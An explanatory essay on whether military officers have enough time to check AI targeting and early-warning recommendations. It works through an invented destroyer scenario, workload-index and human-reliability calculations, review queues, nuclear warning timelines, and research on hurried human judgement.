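# When commanders have too little time to check automated recommendations

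## What it means to have too little time to check

Armed forces use software to sort through sensor data, pick out possible threats and targets, and recommend what to do about them. In many of these systems, an officer reads the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. The software produces a recommendation in seconds or less. To check it, the officer has to look at the evidence behind it, which takes longer, and sometimes the moment for acting passes first. The problem is older than current AI. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early versions relied heavily on intricate decision trees.

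Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an imaginary case in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. A naval intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea is using software that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and records of how vessels in the area usually behave. The software reports with 94 percent confidence that a fast attack craft is closing on the carrier group, weapons ready, and it recommends an attack. The officer reads the score and approves the strike without having time to check whether the intercepted signal really comes from the boat in the picture, or whether the software's training data included that type of hull from that angle.

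Viteznik gives no timings for the scene, so the ones here are invented. The boat is travelling at 40 knots, roughly 20 metres a second, and will be close enough to fire on the carrier after another 2,400 metres, or 120 seconds. The destroyer's weapon needs 30 seconds to reach the boat, which leaves the officer 90. Reading the screen takes her 5 seconds and giving the order takes 10, so she has 75 for anything else. She wants to take a bearing on the signal and compare it with the boat's position (50 seconds), find out how old the satellite image is (40 seconds), and hail the boat by radio and wait for an answer (60 seconds). Done one after another, those checks take 150 seconds.

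The 90 seconds are her decision window, the time from when someone has to decide until the decision no longer matters. Validation means checking a recommendation against evidence well enough to catch an error in it. The validation time is how long a trained person needs for that check under the conditions at hand, here 150 seconds. If two colleagues can share the work with her, all three checks run at once and take 60 seconds in total, which fits within the window. Whether a window is too short therefore depends on the check and the crew doing it.

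The software in the scene is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks actions while a person keeps the formal decision. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of such systems, covers tools ranging from a narrow one that works out what a sniper can see from a given spot to others that use large language models to draft whole courses of action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on.

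Two people may share the human side of the decision. The commander has authority over the decision, while the operator works the console and may have delegated authority. On the destroyer, the captain is the commander and the intelligence officer is the operator. If the captain has not delegated the authority to fire, the intelligence officer's call to the captain also takes up part of the 90 seconds.

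### Reading, checking and deciding

The officer does three separate things: she reads the recommendation, checks it, and decides. Only checking can catch the software's error. The screen shows her what the software concluded, and rereading it gives her no new evidence about whether the conclusion is true. Deciding commits her to an answer without adding any evidence for it.

The confidence score helps less than it seems to. Suppose the 94 percent is accurate, so that six of every hundred recommendations with that score are wrong. The officer still cannot tell whether this is one of the six. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes the same point about machine-learning systems in general: testers can measure how often a system is right but have great difficulty predicting what it will do in a single case.

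Some definitions of human control include time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) defines "meaningful human deliberation" as an operator's capacity to critically assess and compare the machine's options, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. An operator who passively accepts a recommendation does not meet this definition, even if they press the button themselves.

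An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, argues that a person who redoes the machine's work defeats much of the purpose of having the machine, and questions what the person is for if they don't redo it. This dilemma seems slightly overstated, because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. The software may have searched thousands of tracks to pick out one boat, while a single bearing can show that the signal comes from somewhere else. The piece itself also allows for a "sanity check", in which the reviewer asks whether the targets look roughly like the expected kind. That catches mistakes that look absurd to a human but misses plausible ones.

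Validation in the sense used here can catch a bad recommendation, but even a complete check does not supply a missing one. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and a screen on which an AI has highlighted one building. A commander who validates that building thoroughly can learn that it is the wrong one, but learns nothing about the alternatives that the software filtered out.

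### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human control usually focus on the person's place in the machine's cycle of action, or loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches the machine act and can only stop it. In practice, the two roles differ in what happens when time runs out. When the 90 seconds expire for the officer on the destroyer, the ship holds fire if she is in the loop and fires if she is on it.

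Neither definition specifies a length of time, so an operator who approves after a one-second glance is in the loop. American policy also leaves the length of time open. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, that judgement does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that the policy does not prohibit weapons with no person in the loop.

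Officials sometimes describe the policy more strictly than the directive's text does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive's wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 called for an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. An essay in War on the Rocks objects to the word "loop" because it suggests a continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. A missile already in flight is one example. The terms are still useful for saying who must act for an attack to go ahead, but they are not evidence that a check took place.

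### Where the shortage comes from

Amoroso and colleagues call time scarcity inherent when physics or the enemy limits the time available, and induced when the commander's own organisation limits it, for instance through a quota or a queue of machine-generated targets.

Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as their example of inherent scarcity. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. They doubt that AI in warning systems would leave national leaders more of that time, as its advocates hope, by processing sensor data faster. Even an excellent record does not rule out a rare false alarm, and a single one could set off an unjustified nuclear strike, so staff have to check every alarm. Researchers have also found inputs that fool AI systems but would not fool a person, so the staff must look for mistakes that no human observer would make. Because the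 software is opaque, finding out why it raised an alarm takes still more time. If, for example, the software reports a launch four minutes sooner but the staff need five extra minutes to rule out an error, the leaders have one minute less to decide.

This argument shows only that checking could take up all the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements, and warnings from older systems need checking too, so only the additional checking counts against the AI. But they are surely right that anyone who promises that faster software will give commanders more time should estimate both the time it saves and the additional time spent checking.

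Their example of induced scarcity is Gaza, where, according to an anonymous source in the Israeli military's targeting division, superiors judged reviewers by the number of targets they produced. By that account, the time pressure came from the superiors. According to a 2026 essay in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, people under this kind of pressure can be expected to improvise, at best keeping up an illusion of control and at worst hiding their failures.

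A shortage of time can be inherent or induced, and a rough way to tell which is to ask what would happen if the reviewer took twice as long. The shortage is inherent if a missile would land in the meantime, and induced if a weekly total would fall.

An organisation that has induced the scarcity can drop the quota, slow the queue or add reviewers, if it accepts lower output. Inherent scarcity has to be remedied before the event, because headquarters cannot slow a missile down. The remedy can be earlier detection, a shorter check prepared in advance, or a decision already taken. An earlier choice can sometimes lengthen even the time that physics allows. If the captain of the destroyer keeps the carrier group 5 kilometres further from the coast, a boat travelling at 20 metres a second needs another 250 seconds to come into range, provided the sensors detect it as it sets out.

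A rule that ignored the difference could get people killed. Viteznik proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack, but she exempts systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, because a crew that waited would be hit. Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts certain operator-supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need.

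Some cases fall between the two. An army that cuts its reviews short because it expects the enemy to do the same sets its own deadline, but bases it on the enemy's. Much of the military argument for speed concerns such cases.

### The case for speed

That argument usually starts with John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. This cycle, known as the OODA loop, explains how speed can win. If one side completes it in ten minutes and the other takes an hour, the faster side has acted six times by the time the slower side acts, and the slower side is responding to a situation that no longer exists. On a chart in a collection of his briefing slides from Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside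 the adversary's cycle, to make one's own actions hard to predict.

Decision-support software mostly speeds up observing and orienting. As those steps shrink, the human decision takes up more of the cycle until, as White (2026) of the US Army War College puts it, the "decide" step becomes the bottleneck. The Cipher Brief concludes that a force that keeps human review will be orders of magnitude slower than an enemy whose machines complete the whole cycle without it. In *Fighting for Seconds* (2023), an article for the Modern War Institute, John Brennan and Adarsh Kulkarni predict that commanders who once had ample time will have to decide in seconds. Both worked for Scale AI, a company that sells such software to the military, but many people without a commercial interest expect the same.

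Automated systems have brought real gains in speed and staffing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used one such system before 2026 to cut the time it needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, and that it matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. The paper also mentions the attacks on thousands of Iranian targets in a short period this year. Defenders of computer networks perhaps have the clearest need for speed, because a review that takes a week can end after attacks have begun. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, according to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief.

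Waiting for certainty is also a mistake. Probasco and colleagues cite the 40/70 rule that General Colin Powell made famous. Under this rule, a commander needs at least 40 percent of the relevant information, but will tend to decide too late if they hold out for more than 70 percent.

All this does not necessarily justify skipping the check, and Boyd is a poor authority for doing so. Operations researchers complain in INFORMS (2010) that people reduce his work to the claim that the shorter loop always wins. *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (TaoSecurity, 2015) stresses relative tempo and changes of rhythm over absolute speed. In the example above, the side with the ten-minute cycle could spend ten more minutes on validation each time and still act three times in the enemy's hour. The added validation would also make that side harder to trick. White warns that an enemy can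 feed false data to an automated system to provoke a predictable reaction.

Official statements are often unclear about what kind of speed they mean. The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now also calls itself, said in a January memorandum that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Much of the memorandum is about how fast the department buys and fields AI, but it also requires measurements of "operational cycle-time". A unit that has to report its cycle time has a reason to shorten its checks even when no enemy is pressing it.

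### Four responses

The officer on the destroyer has 75 seconds for checks that would take 150. Commanders and operators do two things besides accepting the recommendation or hesitating, which are usually described as her only options. They do one during those 75 seconds and the other long before.

1. She can accept the recommendation unchecked, whether from a considered trust in the system or from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without seeking contrary evidence or in spite of it.
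2. She can hesitate, by waiting for more information or failing to commit to either course, and if the window closes first, the boat comes into range.
3. She can cut the check short and spend 50 of her 75 seconds on the one question most likely to expose an error, which here is probably whether the signal comes from the boat.
4. She and her captain can settle the decision beforehand, by agreeing days earlier which boats, at what distance and after what warning, the destroyer will fire on, and who or what may give the order.

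## Calculating the gap between time needed and time available

In the 1970s, aircraft makers faced a version of the officer's problem. They had to show that a crew could finish all its tasks before the time for them ran out. Douglas Aircraft first applied a method called timeline analysis in 1975, and later submitted the results to the US aviation regulator, at a time when people were arguing over whether two pilots were enough for an airliner. Stone, Gulick and Gabriel, in *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*, reduce the comparison to one number:

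workload index = (time required ÷ time available) × 100

On the destroyer, the officer needs 5 seconds to read the recommendation, 150 to check it and 10 to give the order. That makes 165 seconds of work for a 90-second decision window, or an index of 183 percent. If two colleagues share the checks with her, the work takes 75 seconds and the index is 83 percent.

The Douglas analysts calculated the time available by splitting a flight into segments between milestones, such as releasing the brakes and reaching 1,000 feet. The aircraft's performance determines how long each segment lasts. The analysts calculated the time required by listing everything each pilot must do in the segment, down to moving a hand to a switch, and giving each action a duration taken from published tables, mock-up trials or video of earlier flights. Their estimates for 122 tasks correlated at 0.81 with times from videotape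 of test flights.

The analysts also rerun the calculation for harder conditions, such as when the first officer is incapacitated and the captain takes over the essential duties. The destroyer's crew could do the same for a case with only one colleague to help. The best split of the three checks then takes 90 seconds, and the index rises to 117 percent.

The period has to be short, because an average over a long one hides the peak. For example, the officer's 165 seconds of work are only about 1 percent of a four-hour watch.

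The ratio also changes during the 90 seconds. Dahn, Hendy and Cain, in *Evaluating Operator Loading During System Design*, describe a simulation that recalculates it continuously, dividing the remaining work by the remaining time. After 30 seconds of steady work, the officer on her own has 135 seconds of work left and 60 seconds to do it in, or 225 percent. After 60 seconds she is at 350 percent. With two colleagues, the figure falls from 83 percent to 75 and then to 50. Someone who starts above 100 percent therefore falls further behind when working at a normal pace, so if the officer is going to drop a check, she should choose which one at the start. The simulated operators delay or drop tasks as the pressure rises, and designers can use the record of dropped tasks to see where a mission is likely to break down.

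### Where the 80 percent limit comes from

An index of 100 percent leaves no spare time to deal with problems, so designers often set the limit at about 80 percent. Donald Parks and George Boucek of Boeing explain that figure in their chapter of *Applications of Human Performance Models to System Design* (McMillan, Beevis and colleagues, 1989), the proceedings of a NATO workshop. Observers had seen pilots begin to drop tasks at that level, perhaps because switching tasks also takes time. Parks and Boucek give no data for this observation, and they let the analyst choose another limit. Stone and colleagues knew of no limit accepted across the industry. The 80 percent limit is a sensible rule of thumb from cockpits, but a targeting cell that stays below it isn't necessarily safe.

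A larger problem with applying the index to validation is that Stone and colleagues leave out mental activity, which makes up most of a check. Their table allows 0.17 seconds for pushing a button and 0.20 seconds for verifying that it has lit up, which is a different kind of task from verifying a target.

Parks and Boucek do include some thinking time. They noticed that pilots paused between looking at a display and acting on it, and estimate the pause from the number of different readings the display can show. For displays of less than 8 bits (fewer than 256 equally likely readings), the estimate is 0.27 seconds plus 0.125 seconds per bit. A confidence score in whole percentages has about 100 possible values, or 6.6 bits, so taking it in should take the officer about 1.1 seconds. But the formula covers only the time to read the score, not the time she would need to find out that the software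 is wrong.

To find the time needed, someone has to time trained people on realistic checks, including some with planted errors. Dahn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about decisions in general. They say there is no reliable way to calculate how much information a person must process to make most decisions, so they use observed or predicted decision times instead.

### Doing two checks at once

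Adding up task times assumes that people do one thing at a time. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that their program counts listening while setting a switch as two consecutive tasks, so it overstates the load on anyone who can do both together. The officer, for example, could take the bearing during the 60 seconds she waits for the boat to answer her radio call. Her three checks would then need 100 seconds instead of 150, and the index would fall from 183 to 128 percent.

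How well this works depends on which tasks she combines. In a 1973 book on attention, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described mental effort as a single pool from which all tasks draw. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), credits that book with inspiring his own work, but argues that there are several pools. Two tasks interfere less if they differ in any of these respects:

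- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking, or carrying out a response.
- **Code:** spatial material, or words and other verbal material.
- **Sense:** sight or hearing.
- **Type of vision:** focal vision, which people use to read text and recognise symbols, or ambient vision, which helps a driver stay in lane.

Wickens scores this from 0 to 8. Each of the two tasks gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets another point for each of the four respects in which the tasks compete.

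Suppose that listening for the boat's reply is easy and comparing the bearing with the boat's position is difficult, which makes 3 points. Listening is verbal and uses hearing, while comparing is spatial and uses sight, so the tasks compete only for perception and thought, which brings the total to 4. If she instead compares the bearing while reading the satellite image's time record, which is also easy, the tasks compete for focal vision and sight as well as for perception and thought, and the total is 6. She should compare the bearing during the radio call and read the image's time record afterwards.

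In a driving simulator, a version of the model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well drivers responded to hazards while doing another task, and 92 percent of the variation in how well they did the other task. This fit is impressive, but the comparison covered only nine conditions. The model predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers put steering ahead of everything else.

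Wickens built the model to compare designs, and he warns against using it to judge whether performance will be good enough. It cannot convert the officer's 4 points into seconds. Her true index probably lies between 128 percent, if the two tasks don't slow each other at all, and 183 percent, if she does everything in turn, and she has too little time in either case.

A count of seconds can also understate the workload. In his chapter of the NATO proceedings, Wickens points out that holding more information in memory makes a task harder in a way that is difficult to express as time. An officer who has to remember a bearing while listening to the radio may make a mistake even though both tasks fit into the time available.

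Harris and Scott (2024) combine the two approaches in *Development and Proof of Concept of a Predictive Model of Flight Deck Cognitive Workload*. They put a pilot's tasks on a timeline, have an expert rate each task's difficulty, and add a penalty when two overlapping tasks compete for the same resource. For the landing of a modern airliner, their predictions were comparable to workload estimates on the Bedford scale, a standard rating scale for pilots. "Verifying and checking" is one of their five kinds of task, which makes their model more relevant to validation than the Douglas model. Their model predicts how heavy the workload will be, but a commander also needs to know whether the check will be finished in time.

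### The chance of being too late

The workload index uses one duration for each task, but the same task takes some crews longer than others. Engineers who study the safety of nuclear power plants need the probability that a crew will respond too late, and in 1984 Hannaman and colleagues produced a method for estimating it from experiments in plant simulators. For well-practised actions, their Human Cognitive Reliability model gives:

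P(no response by T) = exp(−[((T/M) − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2)

T is the time window and M is the median response time, by which half of all crews have responded. If T is less than 0.7 times M, the model predicts no response.

In a published example, a reactor's automatic shutdown fails and the crew has to shut it down by hand. The crew normally takes 10 seconds to detect the failure and 15 to act. The analysts add 28 percent for the stress of a potential emergency, which brings the median to 32 seconds. They don't adjust for inexperience or a poor control panel, because this crew is well trained and its panel is good. The crew has 79 seconds before the pressure in the system gets too high. The ratio T/M is therefore 2.47, and the formula gives a failure probability of 0.003.

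The next table covers the same crew with less time available. The middle column shows the workload index for each window, calculated using the median as the time required.

| Window (seconds) | Workload index | Probability of no response in time |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 41% | 0.003 |
| 48 | 67% | 0.105 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 25 | 128% | 0.87 |
| under 22.4 | over 143% | 1 |

Half the crews are late when the median response takes 100 percent of the window, and almost a quarter are late at 80 percent, the limit that Parks and Boucek used. The crew in the original example is reliable because its window is about two and a half times as long as its median response. This suggests that an 80 percent limit based on typical times is much too high for decisions about the use of force, unless being late does little harm.

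The estimate depends heavily on the median, and the published example gives no source for its figure of 25 seconds. If the adjusted median were 40 seconds instead of 32, the probability of failure in the 79-second window would rise from 0.003 to 0.02. Choosing the wrong type of task matters even more, because it can change the result by a factor of up to a hundred. The model has separate curves for practised skills, following rules and working out an unfamiliar problem. Checking why a system flagged a boat as suspicious is probably closer to an unfamiliar problem than to a rehearsed shutdown.

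For the destroyer, the formula gives a 28 percent chance that the officer and her two colleagues will not finish in time, assuming a median of 75 seconds and a window of 90. That figure is only an illustration, since the data come from reactor crews. Newer research may eventually make such estimates less dependent on one setting. In *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang, Boring and Park study how the times for small steps vary. Analysts could combine such data to estimate the time needed for a task that nobody has timed as a whole, although these data are also meant for nuclear plants.

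The model covers only failures to respond in time, which is its most serious limit for this purpose. It counts an operator who approves a false target after two seconds as a success. This hardly matters in the reactor example, because the procedures give the crew only one option and a misdiagnosis is unlikely. But an officer who receives a recommendation to fire can choose wrongly, and the model rates her performance higher the less time she spends checking it.

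### A queue of a hundred recommendations

The same index works for a staff that reviews recommendations all day, where the scarcity is induced. Suppose software produces 100 recommendations a day, a proper check takes an hour, and four reviewers work ten hours each. The checks require 100 hours and the reviewers have 40, so the index is 250 percent.

If the reviewers divide their time equally among the 100 recommendations, each one gets 24 minutes. If they do full checks instead, they complete 40 and leave 60 unchecked. If the staff acts on all 100 recommendations and chooses the 40 at random, the full checks will catch, on average, 40 percent of the errors that fully checking all 100 would have caught. The 24-minute checks are better if they catch more than that. They may well do so if reviewers look at the most revealing evidence first, but not if reviewers need 30 minutes just to open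 the files.

They could also screen all 100 for ten minutes each, which would take 1,000 of their 2,400 minutes and leave time for 23 full checks. That makes sense if the screening is good at picking out the doubtful cases.

The commander still has to decide what to do with the recommendations nobody has checked. Discarding them reduces the number of attacks. Keeping them in the queue creates a backlog of 420 after a week, by which time many of the targets may have moved. Approving them means they go ahead without staff review.

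Ten reviewers would bring the index down to 100 percent. Thirteen reviewers would bring it just below 80 percent, as would keeping the original four and cutting the number of recommendations to 31 a day. Faster software on its own would raise the index, which would reach 500 percent for the original four reviewers at 200 recommendations a day.

### Whether AI buys time in nuclear warning

A missile's flight time is the clearest case of inherent scarcity. Supporters of AI say it would reduce the time required, and Amoroso and colleagues report that they also expect it to make fewer errors. The argument is serious because national leaders with 16 minutes to decide can consult more people and ask more questions than leaders with 12, and fewer errors would mean they face the decision less often. Some of the proposed systems would look for signs of preparation before a launch. If that worked,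 leaders could be warned before the missile was in flight.

Against the time saved, Amoroso and colleagues set the extra time needed for verification, so the disagreement comes down to a subtraction:

net time gained = time saved in assessment − extra time spent verifying the output

In a hypothetical attack, a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Without AI, the staff needs 8 minutes to assess the warning and communications take another 5, which leaves the leaders 12 minutes to decide. AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, which gives the leaders 18.

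| Extra verification | Net time gained | Time left for leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 6 minutes | none | 12 minutes |
| 9 minutes | −3 minutes | 9 minutes |

Making the software faster would help little in the last case. The software has already cut the assessment from 8 minutes to 2, and even an instant assessment would leave the leaders with a minute less than they had before it was introduced. The designers would do better to shorten the verification, for instance by having the software show the sensor data behind its alarm.

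Better accuracy does not remove the need to verify, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the old system raises a false alarm once every ten years and a real attack comes once every hundred. Ten of every eleven alarms are then false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, half of the alarms are still false, which is too many to justify launching nuclear weapons without verification.

Supporters can reasonably reply that leaders could gather and start discussing their options based on the AI's early warning while the staff verifies it, so not all of the verification time would be lost. That would help with convening a meeting, but less with the decision itself. Amoroso and colleagues want leaders to have "quality" time to judge what kind of attack is coming and whether a nuclear response would be lawful, and leaders can't judge the attack properly before they know whether there is one.

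An exercise could provide numbers for this calculation by timing the same staff with and without the software, on both simulated attacks and false alarms. The false alarms would matter most, because staff who trust the software may confirm a false attack as quickly as a real one.

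## How people think when they are hurried

A workload index above 100 percent shows that some work will go undone, but not which part or what the person will do instead. The best-known account of how people judge without working everything out is Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he uses the name System 1 for thinking that runs automatically and quickly, with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control, such as reading a word on a billboard or hearing that a voice is hostile. Most of validation is System 2 work, his name for thinking that takes attention and effort, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or checking a complicated argument.

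In this account, fast thinking constantly produces impressions, and people usually adopt them with little or no change. They start thinking slowly when something surprises them or when no answer comes to mind. This works well most of the time. But a wrong recommendation that looks normal doesn't surprise the officer on the destroyer, and it gives her an answer, so nothing prompts her to check it.

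People can skip checks even when they are not hurried. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones, although they could have caught the mistake with a single addition. Giving the officer more time therefore does not guarantee that she will check the recommendation.

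### Attention as limited effort

Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973) helps to explain why hurry makes this worse. Kahneman argues that people have a single, limited pool of mental effort, and that the task determines how much of it they use, much as a household appliance determines how much electricity a power station must supply. But people respond to demand less well than power stations do. As a task gets harder, they put in more effort, but the gap between what it needs and what they supply keeps growing. They also have less capacity to spare for noticing what goes on around them.

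Kahneman used the width of the pupil to measure effort from moment to moment. In one experiment, he and his colleagues rewarded or fined people ten cents on some trials and two cents on others. The higher stake made little difference to pupil width in an easy task and none in a harder one, while the difficulty of the task made a large difference. The stakes were far smaller than those in combat, and Kahneman calls the study "far from conclusive", but it fits his view that people have little control over how hard they concentrate once they have started a task. If he is right, ordering a tired reviewer to concentrate harder may achieve little.

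Time pressure makes a mental task more demanding. In mental arithmetic, intermediate results fade from memory so quickly that a person who pauses usually has to start again. Kahneman also compares mental work to running, where going slightly faster than a comfortable pace causes disproportionate strain. This is another reason to think the officer's 183 percent understates the difficulty.

*Is attention really effort?* (2018) objects that Kahneman's book never clearly defines effort, and that researchers have rarely questioned the link between attention and effort since. Even without a definition, it is easy to show that attention narrows. In an experiment that Kahneman retells, viewers of a short film count the passes made by one of two basketball teams. A woman in a gorilla suit walks across the court and is in view for nine seconds, but about half the viewers don't notice her. An officer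 absorbed in comparing a bearing could similarly fail to notice that the boat has turned away.

### Judging by what is in view

Kahneman calls another effect "what you see is all there is". People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and pay little attention to what is missing. In an interview with Winerman (2012), *A machine for jumping to conclusions*, he explained that people's confidence depends on how coherent the story is, not on how reliable the evidence is.

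On the destroyer, the satellite picture, the intercepted signal and the record of odd movements make a coherent story. The story would be just as coherent if the signal came from a different boat, because the screen doesn't show that the bearing is missing. Kahneman and Klein add that flimsy, redundant evidence tends to make people overconfident. If the software draws three conclusions from the same old picture and lists them separately, the officer may take them for three independent confirmations.

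Amoroso and colleagues apply the idea to lists of targets. A reviewer can easily see the machine's list, but has to make an effort to find reasons to reject a target or to think of another course of action.

Kahneman and Klein make a similar argument about anchoring, the pull of a first figure on later estimates. Suppose researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, ask another group the same question about $30,000, and then have both estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the distance between the anchors. The high figure brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind, and the low one brings Volkswagens. People affected by anchoring confidently deny that the first figure influenced them.

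Unlike the figures in the car question, a machine's confidence score is evidence if it has been well tested, and the officer should give it weight. But it does harm if it also biases how she reads the other evidence. Suppose she gets a bearing that is just as likely with a harmless boat as with an attacker. Her estimate should stay at 94 percent. If the score leads her to see the bearing as a match, and she treats a match as three times as likely with an attacker as with a harmless boat, her estimate rises to 98 percent even though she learned nothing from the check.

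Amoroso and colleagues offer both effects as possible reasons why people defer to machines. Experiments with automated advice are a more direct test.

### What the critics dispute

Kahneman describes the two systems as "fictitious characters" and says that neither is located in any one part of the brain. Critics who point out that nobody has found two such systems are therefore not contradicting him.

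A more serious criticism comes from De Neys (2023), who finds in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* no solid ground for the belief that people can reach some answers only by thinking slowly. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer a reasoning problem quickly while doing something else, and then get a chance to reconsider. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, this pressure makes analytical answers only slightly less common, and most people who give one after reconsidering had already given it the first time. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately, and found that a single mechanism could account for both.

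*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* defends a more modest version of the distinction between fast and slow thinking, in which fast processes supply a default answer that stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. This version seems to survive the criticism. Whether people have two mechanisms or one, a hurried person has less time to revise a first answer.

The good results under pressure also have a limit. A reasoning puzzle normally contains all the information needed to solve it, so a person with the right habits of thought can solve it at once. The officer may need a bearing she has not yet taken, and her first impression, however good, can't include it.

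### Ways of coping with a deadline

*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews laboratory studies of what people do when a deadline is too short. They tend either to work faster, which psychologists call acceleration, or to filter, which means attending to the information they consider important and ignoring the rest.

Acceleration would help the officer very little. She would have to work at twice her normal speed to fit 150 seconds of checks into 75, and she can't hurry the boat's reply to her radio call.

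Filtering is more promising, but it depends on what the officer considers important. An early study found that hurried people concentrated on negative information about their options, and a later one found the opposite. Maule and Summers attribute the difference to which kind of information mattered more in each task. On the destroyer, the officer might look for signs of an attack if she fears losing the carrier, or for signs of innocence if she fears killing a fishing crew.

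People also skip some options entirely and settle for the first reasonable one instead of comparing them all. This can produce better decisions than a thorough method cut short by the deadline, because when time runs out it is more useful to know something about several good options than everything about one or two.

Others miss the deadline altogether. In one study, more responses came too late as the deadline got tighter, but the same small group of people accounted for all the late ones. If that holds for military staff, exercises could identify who needs more training or a different post. An average response time would not show which people respond too late.

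Time pressure makes people rely more on habits that worked before. It also increases functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing that a familiar thing could serve another purpose. An officer who always checks the bearing first may do so again even when the satellite image is a day old and obviously the weaker piece of evidence.

Maule and Summers also surveyed 220 people, most of them managers or directors, about a recent decision they had made in a hurry. They identified six strategies in the answers, and some respondents thought the pressure had helped them. That is plausible, since other research has found that deadlines can energise people and stop them putting off a choice among many options. But the survey relies on people's own accounts of how they decided, which are often inaccurate, and a manager's hurried decision may take days.

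### How much time people think they have

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes a person's control over a situation as a matter of degree, with four typical modes. Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues quote his definitions in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*. The table paraphrases those definitions, and its examples are invented.

| Control mode | How the person chooses what to do next | Example on the destroyer |
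|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | More or less at random | The officer switches between screens without reading them |
| Opportunistic | By what stands out at the moment | She reacts to the 94 percent |
| Tactical | By looking a little beyond the immediate need | She picks the check she can finish before the window closes |
| Strategic | By looking further ahead, at higher goals | She considers what sinking the boat would do to the wider crisis |

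How people think depends partly on how much time they believe they have, and they can be wrong about that. If the officer thinks she has 20 seconds for checks, she may accept the recommendation at once, even though she could have taken the bearing. If she thinks she has three minutes, she may start by hailing the boat and run out of time before she takes the bearing.

To test the model, Feigh and colleagues had 16 students reschedule a small airline's flights after bad weather or a breakdown. The students had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes to find a schedule that stranded as few passengers as possible, and afterwards they rated which mode they had been in. They reported planning further ahead with 13 or 18 minutes than with 3, and the more time they had, the more they used information that took time to request.

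Some of the bad solutions came, as expected, from students who said they had worked in scrambled mode. Others came from students who reported tactical control with only 3 minutes, and the researchers suggest that these students may have attempted more than the time allowed. This explanation is reasonable, but tactical control also went with poor results at 13 minutes, when time was less of a problem. The students were also novices who rated themselves. The experiment is stronger evidence that time limits affect how far ahead people plan than that misjudging the time leads to bad decisions.

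### How experts decide on the first workable option

Gary Klein, Kahneman's co-author in 2009, made his name by studying people who decide well in a hurry. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews, expecting them to compare two options at most. Kahneman and Klein report that the commanders usually considered only one. Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model:

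1. The commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, and a plausible action comes to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work.
3. If it would work, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if that fails.

Even an expert needs a little time, because recognition is fast but imagining the result takes deliberate effort. Researchers have found the same pattern in other fields, including military command. In a related study, nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how.

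Klein's account of recognition is the best argument against assuming that a quick decision is careless. A captain with years of experience in crowded waters may see at once that a boat is behaving like a fishing vessel. White goes further, arguing that new military technology has in effect automated this recognition step by giving the decision-maker a finished picture.

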